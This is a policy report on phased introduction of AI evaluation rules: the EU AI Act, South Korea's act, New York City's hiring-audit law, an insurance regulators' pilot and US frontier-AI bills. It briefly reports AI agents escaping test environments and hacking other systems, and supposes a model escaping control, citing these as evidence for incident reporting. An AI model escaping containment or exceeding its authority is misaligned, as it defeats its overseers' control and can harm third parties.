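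The high-risk rules will also reach many products slowly. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the deadline, it can generally keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. A company whose CV-sorting system might not meet the requirements therefore has a reason to launch it in November 2027, just before the deadline. The early test results will come mainly from newer systems and substantially altered older ones, which may not be the riskiest.

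### What the early stages taught the EU

The EU wrote in the amending law's preamble that staging allows experience with the parts of the act already in force to inform the parts still to come. It cited delays in standards and in setting up authorities, and a heavier burden on companies than it had expected.

One early duty did change in response to experience. From February 2025, every company that supplied or used AI had to ensure that its staff understood AI well enough. Companies said a strict duty did not suit all of them. The Commission proposed moving the task to governments, which it expected would save businesses €222.75 million a year. The final law still requires companies to take measures to support their staff's understanding, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level.

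The EU corrected this duty after about 18 months, half the time it took to correct the section 404 auditing standard. As with section 404, the correction began with complaints about cost, and the preamble cites no evidence on whether the training helped staff use AI more safely.

The same law added the ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, after such tools had spread widely. So the EU can tighten its rules as well as relax them, and it did both just over eight months after the proposal. A legislature that can act this quickly is less likely to be stuck with a bad test. But the August deadline put unusual pressure on everyone to agree, and a proposal to correct one technical flaw might attract much less attention.

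### Supervised trials that start late

The AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, and one of their official aims is "evidence-based regulatory learning". In a sandbox, a company develops or tests an AI system under an authority's supervision, usually before selling it. The authority writes a report when the company leaves and publishes a summary of its own work each year.

Under the original timetable, every country had to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026, the same day the first high-risk rules were due to take effect. Countries could start sooner, but the law left no time between the two deadlines to use the results. The amendment improves on this by making the sandboxes due four months before the rules for Annex III, but that is hardly enough time to recruit companies and finish a trial, let alone revise a European standard in response.

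Regulators have used sandboxes for longer in finance, with mixed results. A company may improve its product in a sandbox without the regulator acting on what it observed. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of a decade of financial sandboxes that found limited evidence of wider improvements in regulation, even where the participating firms benefited.

*MARLA* also describes two pilots related to the AI Act. In the first, researchers tested for bias in Berry, a chatbot that answers customers of a Luxembourg bank. They began with seven customer characteristics, such as country of origin, and the bank's staff helped expand the list to eleven. Customer service workers then sketched more than a hundred test cases in English, French and German, which the researchers turned into thousands of test runs.

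Berry made no openly discriminatory statements, but its safety filter blocked some requests linked to certain communities as inappropriate while allowing equivalent requests linked to others. The researchers had not designed the test to look for this, and they had to adapt their software before it could process Berry's answers. Berry would have passed a legal test that counted only discriminatory statements, which is an obvious way to test for bias. Piloting the test with one company was enough to reveal this gap.

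The bank decided to adjust the filter. It had no duty to tell a regulator, because the act requires formal reports only for serious incidents and for companies' monitoring of products on sale. If the researchers had not published their work, another bank could have bought the same kind of test and missed the same problem.

The second pilot involved Covenance, an Italian start-up whose AI agent helps companies complete a data protection assessment. The start-up took part in EUSAiR, an EU project that helps countries set up sandboxes, and the project's legal experts played the role of the national authority. The product was not high-risk, but the company volunteered for tests of accuracy and robustness based on the high-risk rules.

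The agent's performance differed so much between English, Italian and French that a test in one language would have been misleading. At first, testers could also trick it into accepting incomplete answers to its checklist. Covenance added safeguards and promised to test the agent in every language it planned to use.

The team in this pilot had no expert in data protection law, so the testers assumed what the correct answers were. If an assumption was wrong, the agent could have lost points for a correct answer or gained them for a false one. Covenance also had to pay for the computing, which limited how much the team could test. In a national scheme, the same arrangement would produce the best evidence about the companies that can afford the most tests.

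Both pilots support the idea that a small trial can find common flaws quickly. They reveal much less about gaming, since both companies volunteered and neither risked a penalty. One of the paper's authors works at the Commission's AI Office, and EUSAiR helped fund the research. Buscemi and colleagues do not claim that their method improved the results. They write that the evidence they would expect from formal high-risk assessments "does not yet exist in mature form".

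In 2022, before the act became law, Open Loop, a programme run by Meta, asked companies to try out parts of the draft. Participants thought the draft's requirement that training data be "free of errors and complete" was unrealistic. The final act requires this only "to the best extent possible". Many others had made the same objection, so the wording might have changed without the exercise. Still, asking engineers to follow a draft rule is an easy way to find requirements that nobody can meet. It can't show whether companies that do meet the rule are safe, and Meta had an interest in lighter requirements.

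### General-purpose models and a code in place of standards

By contrast, duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, began in August 2025, even though the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for these models. It still had not done so by October 2026. Developers of the most powerful models have to evaluate them and reduce the most serious risks.

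A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills the gap. Under its safety and security chapter, these developers can commit to testing their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and to reporting to the AI Office. The legal duty applies whether or not a developer signs, but one that refuses must show compliance in another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

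The EU postponed the high-risk rules mainly because standards were lacking, yet it started the rules for the most powerful models without them. The comparison is imperfect because only a few companies develop those models and a single office supervises them, whereas the high-risk rules will cover companies of all sizes under authorities in 27 countries. Small companies also gain more from a ready-made method than a developer with its own safety researchers does.

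The code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard, because following it does not give a developer a presumption of compliance. This makes the code less convenient for companies but probably easier to correct. If the AI Office finds that a test in the code misses a danger, it does not have to overcome a presumption in favour of everyone who used it. The 2026 amendment kept the code's legal force limited by removing the Commission's power to formally approve it through an implementing act.

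For the first year, developers had duties but the Commission could not fine them. Developers therefore had less reason to disguise bad results, but they used their own tests, so the AI Office could not easily compare their scores. The act's confidentiality rules also protect much of what developers tell the AI Office, so outside researchers cannot easily look for flaws the office has missed.

Buscemi and colleagues also note that national authorities will see many products under the high-risk system and can pass on what they learn to the Commission, whereas supervision of general-purpose models runs almost directly between the AI Office and the developer. A panel of independent scientists can warn the office about risks but has no supervisory power, and Buscemi and colleagues consider its ability to fill this gap untested.

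The Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Four months of enforcement is too short to show whether fines will make developers more careful in their testing or only in their reporting.

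### South Korea's first year

South Korea's AI Framework Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, contains one of the few binding evaluation duties that Schwab and colleagues found in their survey. Under Article 32, companies responsible for AI systems trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify, assess and reduce the risks throughout each system's life, and send the results to the science ministry. A government decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, so the duty can apply to only a few systems.

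The act is less strict about "high-impact" uses, such as medical devices and hiring. Companies must manage risks and keep records, but under Article 35 they need only make an effort to assess the effects on people's rights, so this assessment is not binding.

South Korea's government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fines are small, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000). Companies can be fined for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative, or disobeying an order to correct a violation. A company that assessed its risks badly would therefore receive an order first, and would risk a fine only if it ignored the order.

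South Korea brought its duties into force first and delayed the penalties, whereas the EU delayed the high-risk duties themselves. The Korean approach can produce evidence sooner, because companies have to start work before the penalties apply. The ministry also sets out how companies must carry out the Article 32 assessment in a public notice, which it can revise without the legislature amending the act, so it can ask for better reports if the first ones turn out to be useless.

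But a grace period doesn't by itself require officials to compare the reports or check them against anything. With so few systems above the threshold, the ministry might also receive too few reports to compare. The first year does not end until 22 January 2027, so nobody has seen how companies behave once fines apply. Even then, a $20,000 fine gives a large AI company little reason to comply or to cheat.

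### When a delay is worth its cost

Postponing a test can improve it even if nobody takes it in the meantime, because committees can finish their drafts and authorities can hire staff. But the delay is worthwhile only if it makes the test considerably better, as the earlier five-year example shows.

In that example, introducing the test everywhere at once was worth 27.2 points if the rule was hard to amend. Suppose the government instead postpones the test by 16 months, as the EU did for Annex III, and runs no pilot. If the chance of a flaw stays at 40 per cent, the value falls to about 19.5 points because the public has less time to benefit. To make up for that loss, the extra drafting time would have to cut the chance of a flaw to about 22 per cent.

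Unlike in the example, the EU had no finished test to introduce in August 2026. Companies would have had to choose their own methods, and some would have chosen badly or spent money on records that a later standard made useless. Waiting may therefore do less harm than in the example, but the EU has not measured that harm.

As an intermediate option, the EU could have required companies with Annex III systems to test them from August 2026 by any method they could justify, and to report the method and the error rate, with no fines until December 2027. The standards committee would then have had hundreds of real attempts to compare, and could have seen, for instance, that two respected methods gave opposite results for the same CV sorter. But small companies would have paid for tests that they might later have had to repeat, and countries without a supervisory authority would have had nobody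 to read the reports.

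## New York City's bias audits and the insurance regulators' pilot

Two American schemes have produced more evidence than the EU and South Korea, which have not had time to collect many results from the evaluations their laws require. Since July 2023, New York City has required every employer that uses certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias each year. In March 2026, insurance regulators in twelve states began testing a set of questions about insurers' use of AI, before voting on whether to adopt it as a national model.

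### What New York employers have to measure

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021. It covers tools that score or sort applicants for a job or promotion, such as software that ranks CVs. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is online. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for repeated violations. The city postponed enforcement twice while its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote detailed rules, but it ran no pilot.

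The rules require auditors to calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. Suppose a tool chooses which applicants get an interview:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 120 | 30% | 0.75 |

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor also calculates ratios for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of race and sex.

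US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although rejected applicants might sue under other laws. The city therefore relies on publicity to pressure employers.

The ratio does not measure whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose applicants at random would score close to 1 in a large enough pool. The required calculations also leave out age and disability, so a tool that rejects everyone over 50 could have perfect published ratios.

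Small numbers make the ratio unreliable. If a tool gives every man and woman a 50 per cent chance of selection, an audit of 20 applicants of each sex will still produce a ratio below 0.8 about 46 per cent of the time. With 500 of each, this happens less than once in a thousand audits. An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which avoids some misleading ratios but leaves the smallest groups without a result.

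Employers that use the same tool can avoid the problem of small numbers by sharing an audit based on their combined data, but combining data can hide bias. For example, two employers might each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. If one selects 40 men and 20 women, and the other selects 20 men and 40 women, each has a ratio of 0.5. Together they selected 60 men and 60 women, so the ratio in the shared audit would be 1, which indicates equal selection rates.

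Auditors also have a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they can exclude some historical data, such as data from a particular period, as long as they disclose it. The rules also leave them to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore publish different ratios for the same tool.

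Because employers must publish their results, outsiders can study these weaknesses. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino collected audits made under the law and built software to automate compliance with it. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), identifies problems with the impact ratio, the groups covered and the reliability of the data. Both researchers work for Eticas, an audit firm with its own broader method, so they have a commercial interest in more demanding audits.

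### Why a missing audit proves nothing

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest search for published audits, conducted within a year of the law taking effect. Its 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants about a tool.

The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some probably used no automated tool, and others may have used one but decided that the law did not cover it. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other factors. An employer whose recruiters treat a tool's ranking as one factor among several can conclude that it needs no audit, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider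 cannot distinguish an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all reported ratios above 0.8. Hiring tools may be less biased than critics feared, or employers with bad results may have kept them private. If 100 employers used such tools and the 30 with the worst ratios decided they were exempt, the public would see only the 70 better audits. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain the high ratios, but they could not check this without the unpublished results.

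Interviews with people who worked under the law point to the same weakness. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the city had not established an effective auditing regime. They blamed industry lobbying for narrowing the definition of a covered tool. Auditors had trouble getting data and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each problem was, but they reveal difficulties that would not appear in a published table of ratios.

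A pilot might have missed the problem of null compliance. If the city had ordered audits from 20 employers that it knew used hiring tools, it would have received 20 audits and learned about missing data and small samples. It would not have learned what happens when employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

### Two years of weak enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's department had examined 32 companies and found one that might be breaking the law. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among the same companies.

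The department relied mainly on complaints, and received only two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's information line about hiring tools, operators sent three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place. Better call handling would have solved only part of the problem, because the people with the most reason to complain are the least likely to know that they can. Applicants often do not know that a tool has screened them, especially when the employer discloses nothing, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

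The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The review covered enforcement, not whether the impact ratio is a good measure of bias. If the city enforces the existing rules better without changing them, more employers will publish the same incomplete ratio, which may become more entrenched.

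The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, still treated the law as current in August 2026. The city does not appear to have changed the impact ratio or the definition of a covered tool since enforcement began. This looks like entrenchment, since researchers documented both weaknesses in 2024. Legal procedure is probably not the main cause, because the ratio and the narrow definition are in the department's own rules, which it can amend without a city council vote. It published a first draft of those rules in September 2022, a substantially revised one in December and the final version in April 2023.

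More likely, nobody with influence gains much from a change. A wider definition would make more employers pay for audits, and a more demanding measure might embarrass those already audited. As with OSHA's outdated chemical limits, companies have no reason to complain about a lenient rule. The department may also have had more urgent work, since it enforces many other consumer and labour laws.

### The insurance regulators' four questionnaires

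The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), made up of the chief insurance regulators of the US states, writes model rules and guidance that each state can choose whether to use. In late 2025, its AI working group was discussing version 2.0 of an "AI Systems Evaluation Tool" and hoped to pilot the next version early in 2026, according to minutes from NAIC (2025). By August 2026, the group had renamed it the "AI Risk Evaluation Supplement" to make clear that it adds to existing examinations of insurers.

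The supplement consists of four questionnaires, called exhibits:

| Part | What the insurer has to describe |
|---|---|
| Exhibit A | How many AI systems it uses in each part of the business, and for what |
| Exhibit B | Who is responsible for AI, and how the company tests and oversees it |
| Exhibit C | The purpose, development, risks and limitations of high-risk models |
| Exhibit D | The data that goes into the models |

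A regulator may stop after Exhibit A if an insurer uses little AI or uses it only for low-risk work. An insurer that uses AI to decide claims might have to complete all four exhibits.

None of the exhibits tests an AI system directly. In Exhibit B, for instance, an insurer reports whether someone independent of the developers validates a model, but the regulator does not feed the model 1,000 claims to see which it rejects. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* describes the supplement as neither a certification nor a rating. An insurer therefore can't fail it the way a chatbot could fail the medical test in earlier sections, but a bad answer could lead to a closer examination.

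### Who took part in the pilot

The twelve states are California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Regulators in each state chose which insurers based there to question. Most states picked one to ten companies and two picked more, according to the March minutes from NAIC (2026). Regulators chose more property and life insurers than health insurers, so the pilot may reveal less about AI that decides whether a patient needs treatment.

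*NAIC targets March launch for AI evaluation pilot* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported that participation would probably not be voluntary for the insurers chosen. This would avoid having only confident companies sign up, but the states volunteered, and each could choose insurers that were easy to work with.

The regulators wanted to learn whether the questions would show them clearly how insurers manage AI. Nathan Houdek, Wisconsin's insurance commissioner and the working group's chair, said the group had deliberately made the scope broad and might narrow it after the pilot. In comments collected by NAIC, insurers had already objected that the tool was not ready. They also doubted that one tool could serve both examinations of how a company treats customers and examinations of whether it can pay its debts.

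Some states added the exhibits to examinations they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate survey. The regulators met almost weekly to compare their experiences and had training in data science. By 1 June, at least one state had reached Exhibit C, while others had not yet sent any questions, according to minutes from NAIC (2026). The group planned to base version 5.0 on feedback received by 1 August, so that draft probably draws on more experience with the first two exhibits than with the last two.

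### What the pilot changed

Many of the early problems concerned definitions. Some insurers and their advisers were unsure what counted as AI, or whether a "model" was the same as a "system". An insurer might handle car claims with one system that contains five models, for example one that analyzes photographs of damage and another that detects possible fraud. The insurer could report one or five, depending on how it interpreted the question.

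Generalized linear models caused a related difficulty. Insurers commonly use these statistical formulas to set prices, for instance by estimating how a driver's age affects the chance of an accident. Excluding them could hide unfair pricing, but counting them with newer AI could make a company that uses older methods look like a heavy user of chatbots.

Version 5.0, which NAIC (2026) presented at the end of August, has separate columns for these formulas, for generative AI and agents, and for other models. It also separates models that directly affect consumers from those that could affect the company's finances. A summary of changes to NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* lists other additions, including a request for an inventory of models and questions on explaining AI decisions and overseeing models from outside suppliers. Insurers that refer to a policy document in the Exhibit B checklist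 must now give the page number.

The regulators could make these changes quickly. On 1 June, the insurance lawyer Mary Jane Wilson-Bilik told the working group that its tool might need to cover AI agents specifically, because they can exceed their authority and cause errors in other systems. The draft published three months later defined agents and included questions about them in Exhibit A, which required no new law.

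Most of these corrections made the questions easier to understand or the answers easier to compare. The pilot was less suited to finding out whether the answers were true. At the group's August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a company that rates insurers' financial strength, said the answer he heard most consistently was that a human was "in the loop". He had heard most of this in conversations and had seen little documentation.

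Suppose two health insurers both write that an employee reviews every refusal the AI recommends. Reviewers at one read the medical file and overturn 8 per cent of the refusals, while reviewers at the other approve hundreds an hour without opening a file. The insurers' answers to the questionnaire could be almost identical, but a regulator could expose the difference by asking for a random sample of refusals and the time each reviewer spent on them. Imsirovic similarly suggested looking for examples in which a person had challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process.

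The working group scheduled two more rounds of revision after the August draft, with 30 days for comments on version 5.0 and 14 on version 6.0. It planned to consider version 7.0 for adoption at its national meeting in November 2026, but warned that some states might not finish their pilots by the end of September. The group therefore set the date of the vote before all the evidence was due. It allowed time to improve the questions but named no result that would lead it to abandon them. Mistakes in the adopted exhibits would be easier to correct than mistakes in a binding law, because the exhibits are optional and each state can customise them.

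California, one of the twelve pilot states, has also asked insurers to complete its own survey on AI by 30 December 2026 and planned a public workshop for 15 December that is open to consumers, researchers and technology developers, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The state's insurance department will use what it learns to decide whether it needs further safeguards, so it evidently does not expect the NAIC supplement alone to answer that question.

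### Public results or private ones

New York's results are public, but the answers insurers give to the NAIC questionnaires are confidential. Anyone can read the NAIC's drafts and minutes, and the working group gave public updates throughout the pilot. At a February meeting recorded by NAIC (2026), one speaker stressed the importance of regularly reporting both the feedback and the experience. But researchers still cannot see how an insurer answered Exhibit C or compare its answer with customer complaints.

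| | New York City | NAIC pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to take part | Every employer with a covered tool | Insurers chosen by twelve states |
| What they provide | Bias figures from an outside auditor | Their own answers to questions |
| Who can see it | Anyone | Regulators |
| Main change so far | A promise of better enforcement | New definitions and questions within six months |

Students with no legal powers could find the gap in New York's law because employers had to post their audits. The NAIC depends on regulators to notice comparable flaws, though they can ask for documents the students couldn't see. Mandatory publication can also discourage compliance, because an employer with an embarrassing ratio has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply. An insurer might answer a confidential question more frankly.

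The NAIC corrected its tool much faster, but that doesn't show that pilots work better in general. Insurance regulators already had the power to examine companies and years of practice doing it, while New York gave a new task to a department that depended on complaints. The NAIC was also editing questions, which is easier than persuading employers to accept a wider law. If the NAIC had sent version 4.0 to every insurer in March, it might still have had a clearer version by August, because the exhibits would have been just as easy to edit. And if New York had begun with a pilot, the department might have ignored its results too.

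New York City and the NAIC could each borrow from the other's scheme without changing the timing of their own. The city could require every large employer to file a short statement saying whether it uses a hiring tool and, if it claims an exemption, why. Researchers could then count the exemptions, and the city could check a random sample. The NAIC could publish, without naming companies, how many insurers could not answer each question and how often regulators found an answer wrong.

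## Rules for frontier AI developers in the United States

Only a handful of companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, whereas New York City's hiring law can apply to almost any employer. A regulator would therefore learn little by starting with a few frontier developers and adding the rest later. American lawmakers disagree instead about what to require first. California requires developers to disclose their safety practices, Illinois also requires outside audits, and one bill in Congress would make developers obtain approval before releasing a model.

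### Why California began with disclosure

In 2024, California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047. Before releasing a model, developers would have had to assess its risks, add reasonable safeguards and submit to third-party auditing. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), he acknowledged the risks and agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but stressed the evidence dilemma.

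California's SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It doesn't prescribe a test or require an outside audit. One developer's framework might describe asking each new model 300 questions about biological weapons, while another's might describe watching volunteers attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. Both would comply, and the state could compare the methods before making either compulsory.

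The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Ziosi and her co-authors also support mandatory transparency, but they want California to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The second concern matters because incident reports are the main check on the frameworks. If a model causes harm that its developer's tests should have predicted, the state can check what those tests were. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that in California and New York, many events are reportable only if they cause actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss. If a model escaped its developer's control for a day without hurting anyone, the state might never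 hear about it. Such near misses are probably more common than disasters, so leaving them out removes much of the evidence that SB 53 was supposed to produce.

From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions that determine which models and companies SB 53 covers. The law sets no date for moving from disclosure to compulsory testing, so that step would require new legislation.

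### Assessors first in California, audits first in Illinois

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that can assess AI models and systems. AB 1405 sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, and establishes a state registry of auditors (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). The registry is due by January 2029. Neither law creates a general duty for frontier developers to hire an assessor.

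In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. This requirement is the main difference between the Illinois law and those of California and New York, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is otherwise similar to California's SB 53.

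| | Safety framework and incident reports | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| California | Required | Not required, registry of auditors due by January 2029 |
| New York | Required | Not required |
| Illinois | Required | Required every year |

California's sequence gives auditors time to train and lets the state exclude unsuitable ones before anyone depends on their work. But auditors need clients to improve. If few developers volunteer for audits, California could reach 2029 with many registered auditors who have never examined a frontier model. Illinois has guaranteed that auditors will have clients, but it risks poor work from the first ones.

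Illinois is probably more likely to discover flaws in the audits. A bad report can hurt a developer there, so the state can learn whether auditors resist pressure, but only if somebody compares the reports with later incidents or re-examines some of the models. New York City had two years of bias audits and learned most about their weaknesses from outsiders.

Researchers can't compare Illinois with California the way Bleiberg and colleagues compared states with and without teacher evaluation, because the same few companies sell the same models in both states. If an auditor in Illinois finds a fault and the developer fixes it, Californians get the repaired model too.

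The two laws do allow a different check. Suppose a developer's published framework promises 300 questions about biological weapons, and an auditor in Illinois finds that the company ran only 50 of them on its latest model. California's officials would then know that they cannot assume developers do what their frameworks promise. This would work only if Illinois's auditors report such details and California's officials read them.

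### Six auditors by the end of December

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government had for some time worried about overregulating AI and actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier models. In September 2026, however, the White House reached a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord contained four commitments but no deadlines. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published the dates on 3 December.

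By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

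All six companies take this step at once, without penalties, so the accord could work as a pilot for a later law. The pilot would be fairly representative because it includes several of the leading developers, not just the most enthusiastic ones. An official could ask all six auditors which records they could not see, how long the work took, and whether they had enough expertise to judge the company's tests.

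The accord would be less useful for finding out whether auditors are too lenient. Each company hires its own auditor, and auditors face no legal penalty if a favourable opinion turns out to be wrong. The auditors also arrive a month before the companies' minimum standards are due, so they may help to improve those standards but will have little to audit against at first. If Congress wants to learn from the accord, it will need to ask for results, because the accord sets no date for them.

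### Three bills with different testers

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
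|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval required before release | Yes |
| Government's power over a model | Temporary emergency orders | Can refuse to approve its release | Can block its release |

FRONTIER is the oldest of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows the bill pending in committee. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The details below come from the July text.

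#### FRONTIER's tiers and deadlines

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out three tiers of developer. Developers in each tier must meet the duties of that tier and any below it. The financial thresholds cover the previous three years.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
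| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish a safety framework and have an annual audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain a licensed verification organisation |

These tiers are permanent, although they resemble a staged rollout by company size. The bill sets no date on which smaller developers must also hire a licensed verifier. A company moves into a higher tier when it grows, and then has 90 days to publish a framework and retain an auditor.

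The annual auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework. If the framework calls for 300 questions about biological weapons, the auditor can confirm that the company asked all 300 and recorded the answers. The verifier has to judge whether those questions, together with the company's other precautions, are good enough, which the bill defines as reducing catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. No test can measure that directly, and two careful verifiers could disagree because they value the benefits differently.

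The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the new regulator 180 days after enactment to write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and rules for licensing verifiers. The regulator would have to publish drafts and take comments, as is usual. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks and retain an auditor within a year of enactment. Because both are due on the same day, a company could publish its framework at the last minute, leaving its first auditor almost no record of compliance to examine.

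The 180-day deadline is ambitious. OFHEO took slightly longer than that to correct some equations in its existing stress test, whereas FRONTIER's regulator would have to hire its staff and design a licensing system. With so little time, the agency might copy existing documents, as OSHA did in 1971.

FRONTIER would require the regulator to re-examine the framework requirements every year. Every two years, the regulator would also have to consider whether to raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. It could not lower them, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. Congress's audit office would report annually on whether the verifiers remain independent of the industry. The nine sections described in Trahan's summary include no pilot or expiry date for the verification system.

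The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order restricting a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or for 90 days on a full written finding. Renewing a full order would require a new finding. These limits protect a developer if an evaluation wrongly finds its model dangerous, but the bill has no equivalent protection for the public if an evaluation misses a real danger. The regulator can only punish the verifier later.

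#### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. OpenAI had already openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS.

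As under the 1962 drug requirement, a developer could not sell its product while the evidence was inconclusive. The quality of the evaluation would therefore matter more than under a disclosure law. Developers would complain about models that wrongly failed but not about ones that wrongly passed, so the evaluation could gradually become more lenient over several years.

#### Government testers

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a full draft on 2 December. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills.

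Under the new rules, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, could require companies to specify limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep to them. It could also require enough human oversight to prevent fully automated AI research. Slower growth would give evaluators more time to update their tests. But CAISI would need a reliable measure of capabilities to enforce the limits, so a flawed evaluation could undermine this part of the law too.

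SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company that might have to pay for the damage has a reason to look for dangers the official tests miss. This incentive would be much weaker if courts treated a passed test as a defence.

Government testers do not depend on developers for their next contract. But the government would have to recruit people with rare skills, and if they all used the same methods, they could make the same mistake at every company.

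### Rival verifiers instead of stages

FRONTIER offers a way to avoid entrenchment without introducing the rule slowly. It would let several verifiers use different methods at the same time. Each applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing its benchmarks, metrics and procedures, and how it would keep them up to date. The regulator would license the applicant only if it found every part of the plan adequate.

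Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations, argues that lawmakers cannot write perfect rules for a technology that changes this fast and should not try to make them permanent. It wants verifiers to compete, improve their methods and lose their licences if their work proves inadequate. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, similarly praises FRONTIER for keeping detailed technical standards out of the law.

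FRONTIER would have a considerable legal advantage because most of the method would be in the verifiers' plans, so a verifier could replace a bad set of questions without waiting for a new regulation. The bill would also require the regulator to revoke a verifier's licence if it finds that new technology has made the verifier's methods obsolete. Nothing comparable existed for OSHA's chemical limits.

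If several verifiers competed, a regulator could try five tests at once instead of piloting one, without losing time. But it would have to compare the tests on the same models to learn which was best, and FRONTIER lets developers choose their verifier.

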